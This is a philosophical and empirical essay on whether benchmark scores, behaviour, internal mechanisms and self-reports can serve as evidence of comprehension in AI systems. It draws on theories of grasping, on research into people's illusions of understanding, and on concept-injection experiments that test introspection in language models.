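# Whether measurable proxies can replace first-person understanding as evidence of comprehension in AI systems

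## The question and the terms it uses

Understanding, or comprehension, is a grasp of how the parts of a subject depend on one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) points out that a person can know that it is raining by opening her eyes and still have no idea why it is raining or when it will stop. To understand a spilled cup of coffee, she has to connect the spill with its cause, such as the knee that jostled the table. First-person understanding is the experience of seeing why something is so, and people can often tell from it that they understand. Researchers have no such access to an artificial intelligence (AI) system, so they rely on proxies, measurable things that stand in for what nobody can measure directly. Test scores are the most common proxy, followed by behaviour in use and, increasingly, the system's internal workings. Philosophers, psychologists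 and computer scientists disagree about whether proxies can replace first-person understanding as evidence of comprehension, partly because they use the word "understand" for different things.

### Two ways to predict a fall

*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) reduces the disagreement to two imaginary programs. Each takes a number of seconds and returns the distance an object falls in that time. LOOK-UP holds a table of how far an object was observed to fall in one second, in two seconds, and so on. EQUATION instead computes the distance as d = ½gt², where t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared, so it returns 4.9 metres for one second and 19.6 for two. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%. EQUATION loses marks because its formula ignores air friction, which affected the falls recorded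 in LOOK-UP's table.

Chen and colleagues imagine two scientists who disagree about which of two programs better understands falling objects. Dr Benchmark picks LOOK-UP, which uses a table, because it scored higher. Dr Decode picks EQUATION because its formula captures how distance depends on time, which the table at best leaves implicit. They agree on every fact about the programs, including the scores, but differ over how a score relates to understanding. Dr Benchmark treats performance as constitutive, meaning that scoring well is at least part of what understanding is. Dr Decode treats it as evidential, so a high score is a sign of understanding that other evidence can outweigh.

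Dr Benchmark could change his vote and still hold that understanding consists in performance, because he can count performance on new cases. For 2.5 seconds, a time missing from the table, EQUATION returns 30.6 metres and LOOK-UP has no value to return. EQUATION then performs better, and no one has to look inside it to find this out. The 83% measured performance on only one choice of questions.

### Language models and benchmark scores

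Most of the current debate is about large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model takes text, split into words and pieces of words called tokens, and returns a probability for each token that could come next. A separate rule picks one token, the program adds it to the text, and the model runs again. The model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength called a weight. In pre-training, developers run the network over an immense body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce errors in its predictions. Post-training adjusts the weights further, using worked examples, the preferences of human raters and, for mathematics and code, rewards for correct answers, which a program can check. Many recent models also learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer.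 After training, the weights stay fixed during ordinary use.

This description doesn't settle whether a language model is more like LOOK-UP or more like EQUATION, because the architecture allows both. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) explains that models reproduce some passages of their training text word for word, but that most of their output recombines patterns from many sources. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes a 2017 experiment in which neural networks learned randomly assigned labels perfectly. Random labels contain no pattern, so the networks could only have memorised them. The same kind of network, trained on real labels, classified new examples well. The comparison therefore has to be made subject by subject, usually with a benchmark.

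A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. For multiple-choice questions, a script gives the model each question with its options, checks the letter it produces against an answer key and reports the share of matches. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by late 2025 leading models scored over 90% on MMLU, a collection of undergraduate-level exam questions in subjects from chemistry to law, and over 80% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The report also describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice.

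A percentage hides several choices, which Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, write out in full. Their definition starts from a set of questions, a probability of drawing each one, a set of possible answers that includes "I don't know", and a function that scores every answer from 0 to 1. A system understands the domain if it meets two conditions:

- its average score, weighted by those probabilities, reaches a pass mark, for example 0.7;
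- its chance of giving a "ridiculous" answer, one that scores 0, is negligible, for example below 0.001.

For a 95% chance of getting through 100 questions without a ridiculous answer, the rate r of such answers must satisfy (1 − r)¹⁰⁰ ≥ 0.95, so r can be at most about 1 in 2,000.

Both falling-object programs score above a pass mark of 0.7, but whether they stay under the limit on ridiculous answers depends on the scoring rule. If every wrong answer scores 0, both far exceed the limit, since 17% of LOOK-UP's answers and 24% of EQUATION's are wrong. If near misses get partial credit, EQUATION may stay under the limit, because leaving out air friction makes only a small difference for a heavy object on a short fall. Whether LOOK-UP does would depend on what it returns for times outside its table and on whether a blank gets any credit.

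### Which system, and which subject matter

Chen and colleagues put every question about machine understanding in the form "Does S understand T?", where S is a system and T is the target, the thing it is supposed to understand. They distinguish four levels at which one can specify S. A base system is a general technique, such as transformer-based language models as a class. A trained system is one model with its weights frozen. An embedded system is a trained model with access to tools, the internet or a person's hints. A distributed system is all the models, tools and people taken as one unit. People mix these levels in everyday talk. For instance, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with a chat interface and web access.

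Scores depend on whether a model is assessed alone or together with its tools and users. Lin cites GeneGPT, a language model connected to public genetics databases, which scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. If that 0.83 reflects an understanding of genomics, that understanding belongs to the model and the databases together. Lin's medical example also involves people. In a 2024 randomised trial, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than physicians with conventional resources, a difference that could easily be chance, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional group. A follow-up trial changed how clinicians and the model worked together, having them assess each case separately before the model wrote a synthesis of the two assessments. Clinicians' accuracy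 rose to between 82% and 85%, compared with 75% with conventional resources.

T, the thing being understood, needs to be specified with the same care. "Language" might mean the meanings of words or the syntax of English, and we hold a tenth-grader and a prize-winning mathematician to different standards when we ask whether they understand arithmetic. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) discusses a case where the answer depends on a fine distinction. Models that have learned "A is B" in training often fail to infer "B is A". For example, they can name a celebrity's parent but cannot name the celebrity when given the parent. The same models reverse such facts without difficulty when the facts are in the prompt. They apparently understand that the relation runs both ways for facts in the prompt, but often not for facts stored in their weights.

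The question "Does AI understand?" has no answer because it specifies neither a system nor a target. Even when both are specified, understanding can be a matter of degree. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) criticises the assumption that a machine either has a cognitive capacity at the human level or lacks it entirely. That assumption makes it far too easy to infer from failure that a capacity is absent, since any significant gap between human and model scores would prove it. Failures can also have causes unrelated to the capacity being tested. Van Duijn and colleagues note that a child may fail a test because she does not follow the wording of the question, and a model may fail because it cannot produce the required answer format.

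### Two accounts and two further requirements

On an ability account, to understand something is to be able to do the right things with it, such as answering questions, making predictions, or working out what would have happened if things had been different. Leyton-Brown and Shoham hold a pure version of this account. They offer their two conditions as a definition of understanding, and argue that looking inside the system adds nothing to what its answers show. But nobody can ask a system every question in a large domain, so a real test uses a sample, and the result is evidence about the system's average performance over the whole domain. So even on this account, the score a laboratory publishes is evidence of the wider ability that constitutes understanding. It is hard to decide how broadly to define that ability. If EQUATION predicts well in a vacuum, it might understand falling objects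 in general, or only medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum.

On a model-based account, understanding something means having the right internal representation or process. "Model" here means an inner model of the subject matter, which a language model may or may not contain. In Freeborn's explicit version, a system understands some property of a target when it contains an internal model that tracks real regularities, has stable links to the target and supports reliable prediction. He counts a regularity as real if some finite description of it compresses the data better than a plain list would and predicts much more reliably than chance. The formula d = ½gt² meets this definition because it replaces an endless table of values. On this account, a system that only memorises its training data has no understanding, however high it scores.

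Model-based accounts must say which internal properties count as understanding and how to detect them. A system might also have the right internal properties but fail to use them well. Chen and colleagues imagine a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who commonly misapplies it. Most people would hesitate to say that this person understands the law. Freeborn's account guards against such cases by requiring reliable prediction, which is an ability. Chen and colleagues use the term "hybrid" for accounts that combine internal properties with abilities.

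Either account can add a requirement about causal history. Under that requirement, an image classifier's "class 949" is a class of strawberries because the training pictures showed strawberries and the people who labelled them were referring to strawberries. Whether a language model inherits such a link from the people who wrote its training text is disputed. Among the falling-object programs, the requirement partly favours the table in LOOK-UP. If its entries are real measurements, the program has a direct connection to actual falls, though perhaps only of those objects, in air, on Earth. That connection would still be weak evidence that LOOK-UP understands gravity.

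The other possible requirement is phenomenal, which means that it concerns what an experience is like for the one who has it. In an example that Chen and colleagues borrow from the philosopher Stephen Turner, a girl of 13 hears from her mother that she has no idea yet what love is. The mother means that her daughter lacks an experience, not that she misunderstands the word. Chen and colleagues suspect that where experience matters, it is needed to form the right inner representation, and that this representation constitutes understanding. Others tie experience more closely to grasping, the step from believing or knowing something to seeing it for oneself. LOOK-UP and EQUATION are hard to rank by this requirement, since there is no reason to think that either experiences anything.

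### Three sources of evidence and three questions

Evidence of understanding can come from the subject's own report, its behaviour or its internal mechanism. Defays (2026), in *Forms of Understanding in Artificial Intelligence*, compares the three and finds none sufficient alone. When asked in February 2026 whether it understood the text it generated, ChatGPT answered, "No. I predict patterns based on training data." Defays advises caution with such a denial because developers train these systems not to attribute consciousness to themselves. Behaviour is also ambiguous, because very different processes can produce the same output. This worry underlies John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment about a person who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book.

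Van Duijn and colleagues rank mechanistic evidence highest, provided that researchers show that the model uses the information they find in it, not just that the information is there. They also report that such evidence is scarce. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that findings about how language models work internally undermine the view that these models merely imitate, but only when combined with a theory of what understanding is. Lyre (2024), in *Understanding AI*, divides the methods more finely, into five, finds that none gives conclusive results, and puts most weight on applying philosophical theories of meaning to the systems.

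To ask whether proxies can replace first-person understanding as evidence of comprehension is to ask three things at once:

1. Is first-person understanding part of comprehension?
2. Is it good evidence of comprehension?
3. Can other evidence do its job?

Someone who accepts the phenomenal requirement as part of understanding will answer yes to the first question, and a pure ability theorist will answer no. Neither answer settles the second, because a feeling of understanding could be a reliable or an unreliable sign of understanding even if it is not part of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Henk de Regt argues that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for genuine understanding.

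The third question also stays open however the first is answered. If experience is part of comprehension, no test score can make up for its absence, but a score could still be evidence that experience is present, as a wince is evidence of pain. People read a wince as pain because they wince when they are in pain themselves, but nobody has established a similar link between an AI system's test scores and any experience.

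## What first-person understanding is

Suppose you have gone over every step of a proof, and someone you trust or a computer has confirmed that the conclusion follows from the premises, but you still can't see how. After going through the steps many more times, you see it. Bourget (2015), in *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding*, uses this case, the "opaque proof", to illustrate what he means by grasping. Your belief that the conclusion follows became no firmer, but your grasp of it improved.

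His other cases have the same pattern. Jane has smoked for over fifteen years and knows the dangers as well as anyone. Then a colleague who also smokes gets lung cancer, and Jane quits for good. She had always known that some of the smokers around her would fall ill, so the news gave her no reason to raise her estimate of her own risk. At school, Bourget easily learned that the Sun has about 1.3 million times the volume of the Earth, but he grasped it better once he pictured a basketball next to an apple seed. The last case, adapted from a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson, is about Mary, who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She knows all the physical facts about colour but can't see or imagine colour. She knows that ripe tomatoes are red, yet she grasps this only when she leaves the room and sees something red.

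It's debatable whether belief stays constant in all of these cases. Some philosophers think Mary learns a new fact about what red is like, though Bourget's description fits the common reply that she comes to know an old fact in a new way. Jane's distress about her colleague may have made her quit without changing her grasp of the risk. Bourget accepts that this can happen but stipulates that it didn't happen to Jane, so her case illustrates his idea without independently supporting it. He has a better answer for a related example, in which pictures of a few people in need move donors more than statistics about millions do. He argues that emotion can't explain this difference, because the stronger emotion is what needs explaining.

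In each case, the person has a moment of understanding and keeps a lasting grasp afterward. Mary still grasps what red is when she is asleep. Bourget treats this lasting grasp as a disposition to have the moment again when needed, so his theory is mainly about the moment.

Grasping an idea in this sense doesn't require the idea to be true. A person can grasp Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, even if it is false. The philosopher Stephen Grimm uses the term "subjective understanding" for a grasp of how ideas fit together, whether or not they are true. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology*, a self-proclaimed psychic sees someone trip and believes he caused the fall. His account makes sense to him, but he doesn't understand why the person fell. Someone can therefore have an excellent first-person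 grasp of a false account, and only checking the account against the subject matter would show that it is false.

### Inference or experience

Bourget considers two main theories of what happens in the mind when someone grasps a proposition. On the inferential theory, a thought is a grasp of a proposition to the extent that it has the right inferential connections to the person's other mental states. Most earlier proposals are of this type, including Grimm's view that grasping a system is the ability to anticipate how some of its elements would behave if others were different. Bourget counts the step from a thought to an intention as an inference, because Jane could already draw every other conclusion about smoking. On the phenomenal theory, to grasp a proposition is to have a conscious experience with that proposition as its content. Bourget defends this theory, largely by arguing against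 the inferential one.

He begins with a problem about counting consequences. If grasp is the share of a proposition's consequences that a person can infer, someone who can infer 10% of them has a 10% grasp. But every proposition has infinitely many consequences and a brain can draw only finitely many, so everyone's grasp is zero. If we ask instead what a perfect reasoner would infer, the share is always 100%, and nobody can fail to grasp a proposition they can think. The zero appears only because every consequence counts equally, though. If the most important consequence has a weight of 1/2, the next 1/4, the next 1/8 and so on, the weights add up to 1, and a person who can draw just the first three has an 87.5% grasp. Leyton-Brown and Shoham's definition of understanding similarly assigns a probability to each question. The inferential theorist still has the hard task of justifying the weights.

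Bourget also argues that a person can make all the right inferences about something and still not grasp it. He knows that the Sun's volume is about 1.412 × 10¹⁸ cubic kilometres, and he can infer that the Sun is bigger than his house, but he doesn't think he really grasps how big it is. If the numeral stood for a number ten times larger, nothing running through his mind would be different. With large numbers, he suggests, we mostly grasp the numerals and the rules for handling them. In decimal notation, 7 × 100 = 700 is obvious, but the same fact in binary, 111 × 1100100 = 1010111100, is not. If we grasped the numbers themselves, both would be obvious. Besides the imaginary case of Mary, he cites Knut Nordby, a vision scientist with no colour vision, who wrote that his thorough knowledge of the physics and physiology of colour could not help him understand its true nature.

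Nordby lacked something, possibly an ability other than inference. He couldn't pick out a ripe tomato by its colour, and he couldn't remember or imagine red. In the 1980s the philosopher David Lewis argued that Mary gains only abilities of this kind when she leaves the room. If he was right, the colour cases defeat only accounts of understanding that include no ability beyond inference. But imagining red is an experience, so an ability theorist who makes it part of understanding red also makes experience part of that understanding.

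The Sun is a weaker example. Its volume is about 1.3 million times the Earth's, so its diameter is about 109 times the Earth's. Someone who has seen a scale drawing can say at once that roughly a hundred Earths would fit across the Sun, while someone who knows only the volume ratio has to calculate a cube root. The drawing may improve a person's grasp by making such inferences quick and easy.

Conversely, Bourget argues that people can grasp something without inferring much from it. He holds that if you look at the shape of a page, you grasp that shape perfectly, even if you can't work out that two identical triangles would make it up. He also borrows an example about an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. After playing with one, you might understand why planets sometimes seem to move backwards across the sky without being able to put it into words.

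Neither example settles the matter. A person can see a shape without understanding how anything depends on anything else. The orrery counts against the inferential theory only if people can put into words whatever they can reason about. Someone who can't explain the backward motion may still be able to turn the handle and point to where it will happen next, which is the ability Grimm describes.

It seems informative to say that Jane quit because she finally grasped the danger. Bourget argues that this explanation is circular if grasping the danger just is being disposed to form the right intentions: she became disposed to act on her belief because she became disposed to act on her belief. This is a good objection if Jane's grasp is only the disposition to quit. It is weaker if her grasp is a wider set of dispositions, such as to worry about her cough and plan for an illness, and quitting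 is one of several results.

Finally, Bourget argues that grasp improves a lot in his cases while inferential ability hardly changes. This is plausible for Mary but not for the opaque proof. A student who sees why a conclusion follows can usually say which step would fail without a given premise, and can adapt the argument to a similar theorem. If she could do neither, her teacher would doubt that she saw why the conclusion follows. Bourget's argument is therefore weakest for the proof, which matters most for judging AI systems because it is the case that most resembles comprehension of a subject.

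### The experience of a proposition

On the phenomenal theory, an opaque proof is hard to grasp because the relation between its premises and conclusion is hard to bring into consciousness. Bourget means an experience of the proposition itself, not the "aha" feeling, which people can have without grasping anything. Philosophers disagree about whether people have conscious experiences with fairly abstract contents, as his theory requires, in addition to experiences of sights, sounds and pains. Many people notice no such abstract experiences when they think. Bourget replies that noticing an experience requires further processes, including memory and language, so most of the experiences involved in thinking could go unnoticed.

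That reply makes first-person understanding harder to use as evidence. If people can grasp things through experiences they don't notice, they can't always tell by introspection whether they have understood. Their reports of understanding could then be unreliable even if understanding is an experience.

Bourget later revised the theory in *A Phenomenal Theory of Grasping and Understanding* to allow for partial grasp. A thought is now a grasp of a proposition to the extent that it consists of experiences of "close versions" of the proposition's constituents. For example, a girl looking at a scale drawing thinks something like "the Sun is this much larger than the Earth", and her experience of the two spheres supplies the "this much". Her grasp is incomplete because she doesn't experience the Sun itself. Bourget gives no measure of closeness, a gap much like the inferential theorist's missing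 weights.

Bourget also has a new answer to cases like the proof. Sue, a philosophy student, can recite a definition but can't tell whether a tricky claim that uses it is true. After years of training, she can hold the claim's whole logical structure in mind and see that it is true. Bourget agrees that her reasoning has improved. His explanation is that she reasons in conscious inner speech and has learned to experience the structure of the sentences. He accepts that we can imagine the same processing happening unconsciously, but claims that people actually do it consciously.

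This limits what his theory implies about machines. Bourget treats "grasping" as the name of a natural kind, whose nature we discover by studying clear examples. People who find it natural to say that a language model understands a prompt are, in his view, like people who know no marine biology and call whales fish. But the comparison doesn't settle the matter, because we don't yet know that consciousness is the deep feature the clear examples share. They might instead share a way of holding many relations together, which in people happens to be conscious. A machine could then belong to the same kind. It is hard to tell which is true by studying only people, because in people the two features occur together.

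### Matching thought to experience

In *Why Mary Left Her Room*, McSweeney accepts Bourget's arguments against the inferential theory but holds that having an experience isn't enough for grasping. She describes an expert who has learned about agave plants from books without pictures. The expert can state how two species differ, but she can't tell them apart by sight or picture the difference. In a variation on Mary's story, colour so overwhelms Mary that she never connects what she sees with what she already knew. Each woman has the relevant knowledge and experience but hasn't linked them.

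McSweeney takes her account of this link from the philosopher Edmund Husserl, who called it fulfilment. A person has an experience that presents something, for example by seeing or imagining it, and a thought that is about something without presenting it this way. In a further mental act, she matches the two. Each match usually gives only a partial grasp, and repeated matches improve it. Jane matches her colleague's illness with the thought that his smoking caused it, which improves her grasp of the general fact that smoking causes cancer. McSweeney's agave expert would fit an ability account just as well, because what the expert lacks shows in what she can't do. McSweeney allows that the two camps may be talking about different things.

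Another phenomenal account identifies grasping with clear perception, a distinct kind of conscious experience. On this account, clarity explains the abilities that go with understanding, and nobody can acquire it from another person's word, so testimony can't transmit understanding. That fits the opaque proof, where a trusted person's word gave you knowledge but not understanding. But an ability theorist can explain this too, because hearing that a theorem is true doesn't enable a student to adapt its proof.

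### Chalmers's three kinds of understanding

If the two camps are describing different things, separate names would help. The philosopher David Chalmers distinguished several kinds of understanding in a talk on language models, UQAM's *Stochastic Parrots or Emergent Reasoners* (2024). As Defays reports the division, there are three:

- explanatory understanding, which you have if you can explain the thing;
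- use-based understanding, which you have if you can use it appropriately, for instance to answer questions or draw inferences;
- phenomenal understanding, which you have if you have the subjective experience of understanding it.

A student who finds a theorem's proof opaque may still be able to apply the theorem correctly. She then has use-based understanding of it, even though she can't explain why it holds and has no experience of seeing why. Phenomenal understanding, defined as that experience of seeing why, is closer to the "aha" feeling than to Bourget's experience of the proposition itself, so the term is used for two different experiences.

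In his slides for an earlier debate, *do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*, Chalmers (2023) drew a simpler contrast between behaving as if one understands and experiencing as if one understands. He thought that the language models of the time might do the former without the latter, and suggested that whether they really understood beyond that was at some point a verbal question. He is right that people can define the word as they like. But we also use it to predict how someone will handle a new problem, and which of the three kinds of understanding best supports such predictions is a question of fact.

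### Understanding without an inner event

Ludwig Wittgenstein denied that understanding is an inner event. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he imagines A writing down the numbers 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 while B watches. Suddenly B says, "Now I can go on." Many different things might have happened in B. He might have tried formulas until he hit on n² + n − 1, which the next number confirmed. He might have noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10. He might have recognised the series at once, or he might have said nothing and written 41.

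These cases share no obvious inner event, and none of the events would guarantee understanding, since the formula could occur to B without his understanding the series. Wittgenstein makes a similar point about mental pictures. If a drawing of a cube comes to mind when you hear the word "cube", the drawing doesn't determine how you will use the word, because under a different method of projection it would fit a triangular prism. Even if researchers found a process that occurred in every case, they would still need a reason to call it the understanding.

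On Wittgenstein's account, circumstances such as B's having learned algebra and used formulas before justify him in saying "Now I can go on." The words are then more like a signal than a description of a mental state, and others judge whether B used them correctly by what he does next. If he hesitates and gets stuck, they may say that he was wrong, but they may also say that he could go on a moment ago and now can't. Wittgenstein compares B's case with suddenly remembering a tune. You say "Now I know it" and sing it, though the whole tune can't have run through your mind in that instant.

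A phenomenal theorist can accept much of this. Bourget already treats lasting grasp as a disposition, and he could say that B's varied experiences all present the same pattern. When B simply writes 41, though, Bourget would have to suppose that B either had an unnoticed experience or drew on a disposition to have one. Wittgenstein's examples weaken the reason for believing either claim without ruling it out, because we would credit B with understanding the series even if we knew nothing about his experience.

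Ability accounts specify which performances matter for understanding. Chen and colleagues describe the philosopher James Woodward's view that "seeing" or "grasping" something is being able to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. On this view, memorising a proof isn't enough, because a student can do that without knowing what would happen to the conclusion if a premise were weaker. An outside observer can also test for this ability. Mary remains a difficulty, since in her room she could answer any such question about light, eyes and brains. An ability theorist must either say that she lacks no understanding or count her inability to recognise and imagine red as a lack of understanding.

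### Meaning without conscious access

The physicist Roger Penrose holds that understanding, in the normal sense of the word, requires awareness, and John Searle's Chinese Room supports a similar conclusion. *Understanding without Consciousness* (Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi) argues that such views confuse meaning with conscious access to meaning. Its main example is the mathematical notion of a group, a set with an operation that obeys a few simple rules. When Évariste Galois introduced the notion in the nineteenth century, it already had many properties that nobody had thought of. Mathematicians discovered these properties later, but the properties did not depend on anyone being conscious of them.

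They explain the sense in which such properties exist using a criterion from the physicists Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen: if you can predict the outcome of a test with certainty, something real corresponds to it. A property of groups is real in this sense if a mathematician who looked for it under the right conditions would be certain to find it. They argue that meaning is likewise a structure of relations that doesn't depend on anyone's experience of it. They conclude that a system can work with this structure without being conscious, and that language models genuinely understand language.

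The example of groups shows only that a structure can exist without consciousness, not that anything can understand it without consciousness. Before mathematicians discovered a given property of groups, the property existed but nobody understood it. To conclude that understanding doesn't require consciousness, one must also assume that sensitivity to the structure is enough for understanding. Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi accept this premise and apply it consistently. They agree with Searle that his original room doesn't understand Chinese, because its primitive rule book contains no model of how meanings relate to one another. Their account of understanding therefore requires a model but not phenomenal consciousness, and someone who thinks understanding requires both will reject their premise.

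### Experience as a way to acquire understanding

An intermediate view is that people may need experience to acquire some kinds of understanding, but the experience is not part of the understanding itself. Similarly, a student may need a teacher to learn algebra, but the teacher is not part of the student's understanding of algebra.

One of Bourget's later examples shows how hard it is to tell the intermediate view from his own. Annie loves animals and knows in detail how those raised for meat live and die, but she eats meat anyway. After visiting a slaughterhouse, she becomes a vegetarian. Bourget finds it obvious that conscious experience helped cause the change, but less obvious that experience is part of her grasp. He argues that it is, because when she later turns down meat she thinks "I don't want this", and her memories of the suffering cows supply the content of "this". On the intermediate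 view, the visit changed how her brain represents the facts, and the new representation guides her whether or not she relives the visit.

Bourget remarks that if Mary lost every memory trace of colour after seeing it, we would not say she still grasped colours. Both views can explain this. A phenomenal theorist thinks the traces matter because they let her experience red again in imagination, while on the intermediate view they matter because of the information they hold. A better test would be a person who kept the information but lost the ability to relive the experience.

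If experience is only a way of acquiring understanding, there may be other ways, and whether experience is needed could depend on the subject. Chalmers makes a similar point about the senses using the "floating man" of the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna, a person created in mid-air with no sensations who would still know that he exists. Such a person might also be able to think about mathematics. Chalmers concludes that understanding in general doesn't require senses, but that a system without them could not fully understand redness or how to ride a bike. Sensing is not the same as conscious experience, since a camera can feed images to a program that experiences nothing, but understanding may also depend on experience for some subjects more than others. According to Chen and colleagues, a scale image of the Sun and the Earth might deepen a person's understanding, or it might give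 her a different kind of understanding that no unconscious being could have. It is easy to believe that there is such a further kind of understanding for redness, but much harder to say what a system would lack if it could explain every step of a proof and work out what follows from different premises.

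## How far reports of understanding can be trusted, in people and in models

We usually find out whether people understand something by asking them, and they answer according to how well they feel they understand it. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested how reliable such answers are. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants first learned to use a 7-point scale of understanding from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, including a zipper and a can opener. Next they wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of the items, answered questions that required knowing the mechanism, and read expert explanations. Finally they rated their understanding again on the same scale.

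Participants rated their understanding of mechanisms lower after writing explanations of them than before. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of national capitals, film plots or how to cook pasta, so general overconfidence can't fully account for the illusion.

One likely cause is that people mistake knowing what a device does for knowing how it does it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that this mistake is easy to make in English. Someone who can't pair her phone with a speaker will ask "How does this work?" when she wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. On an ability account, a person who zips up a coat every morning does understand something about zippers, but she mistakes knowing how to use one for knowing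 how it works.

In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers and colleagues (2023) found in three studies that trying to explain one thing also lowers people's ratings of how well they understand other things. After trying to explain how a zipper works, people also reported knowing less about how snow forms. Researchers had long assumed that ratings fall because explaining something exposes the gaps in a person's knowledge of it. Perhaps the attempt changes what people think a good explanation requires. Whatever the reason, the second rating isn't simply a corrected version of the first, and researchers can't tell which is closer to the truth without testing what the person can do.

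### Judging one's own comprehension

A person could overrate her understanding of every topic by the same amount and still know which topics she understands best. Research on metacomprehension, people's judgement of their own comprehension, measures how well they make this comparison. Readers study several texts, rate how well they understood each one and take a test on each. Researchers then correlate each reader's ratings with her scores. A correlation of 0 means that the ratings don't help predict the scores, and 1 means that both put the texts in the same order. In a 2020 meta-analysis, Anja Prinz, Stefanie Golke and Jörg Wittwer found an average correlation of 0.24. Chunliang Yang and colleagues found an average of about 0.18 across 115 studies in 2023.

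Many of these studies use a gamma correlation, which is the share of pairs of texts that a reader orders correctly minus the share she orders incorrectly, leaving out ties. A gamma of 0.24 means she orders 62% of the pairs correctly, compared with 50% by guessing. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because luck affects the scores when a test has only a few questions per text.

The philosopher J. D. Trout argued in 2002 that a sense of understanding is no sign that an explanation is correct, because hindsight bias and overconfidence often produce it. He later added fluency, the ease with which the mind takes something in, as another cause. A familiar story in simple words is easy to absorb, and people can mistake that ease for insight. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, Keil (2010) describes laypeople's explanations as coarse and full of gaps, and adds that scientists may not be so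 different.

The feeling of understanding still has some value as evidence, despite Trout's argument. A signal counts as evidence if it occurs more often when the thing it signals is present. Someone who has mastered a proof goes through it more easily than someone who hasn't, so fluency can be a sign of understanding. If all you know is that a reader rated her understanding of one text higher than another, the odds that she understood it better are about 1.6 to 1 rather than even. That is weak evidence, and a decent quiz would outweigh it.

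The feeling of understanding loses what value it has as evidence when something else makes the material easy to take in. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may think they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI system, and predicts that such illusions will grow as access gets easier.

### What a model says about itself

A language model's statement that it understands something is even weaker evidence. Its training text is full of people describing what they understand, doubt and feel. Lindsey (2026) points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that a model can learn from such text to act as if it were introspecting, whether or not it is. Post-training then shapes how the model describes itself, and could produce a confident "yes" as easily as the denial that Defays got from ChatGPT. If a model would give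 the same answer whether or not it understood, its answer is not evidence either way.

To find out whether a report depends on an internal state, researchers need to know the state independently of the report. They can set a specific representation in a language model and then ask the model about it, but nobody can do this with a person, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) notes. Lindsey, who works at Claude's developer, Anthropic, used this method to test for introspection, a system's access to its own states by a route that outside observers lack.

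To plant a concept such as "dust", Lindsey first recorded the model's activations, the numbers that its units pass from layer to layer, just before it replied to "Tell me about dust." He subtracted the average activations for other words, which left a list of numbers, or vector, that represents dust. In a new conversation, he told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into it, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. While the model processed this question and wrote its answer, he added the vector to its activations at one layer. He used the same prompt whether or not he planted a concept.

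Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the answers. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought, named the right concept, and claimed detection before mentioning the concept. The last condition matters because a model steered towards the concept of dust may start writing about dust, and could then infer from its own words that it had been steered.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the most effective layer and strength. When Lindsey planted nothing, the publicly released Claude models produced no false alarms in 100 trials. That result is compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, still far below 20%. He also checked whether the vectors simply made the model more likely to say yes, and found that they didn't increase its "yes" answers to unrelated questions whose answer was no.

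In one failed trial, Lindsey planted "ocean" and the model denied detecting anything, then added that the ocean remained calm. In successful trials, the model often described how the thought felt, for example as a gentle intrusion, but the experiment could confirm only that it had detected the thought and named it correctly. Lindsey warns that the model may have made up the rest.

In another experiment, he inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's response and then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. When he had also inserted "bread" into its activations for the earlier text, it more often claimed that it had meant to say the word, and it gave a false reason. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier internal states, which is some evidence of introspection. People also give false reasons. Van Duijn and colleagues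 recall experiments from 1977 in which participants confidently explained their choices with reasons that had not caused them.

### Replications in open models

Outside researchers can't alter the activations of Anthropic's models, but they can alter those of open models, whose weights anyone can download. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two of the largest open models. Both models detected planted concepts far more often than they correctly named them. When Alibaba's Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without reliably identifying what it is, and then guess.

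Their control questions gave less reassuring results than Lindsey's. At one of Qwen's best settings, the model also claimed in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands. It claimed to detect a planted thought more often than that, so the effect survives the control at that setting. At many other layers, though, it was just as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself.

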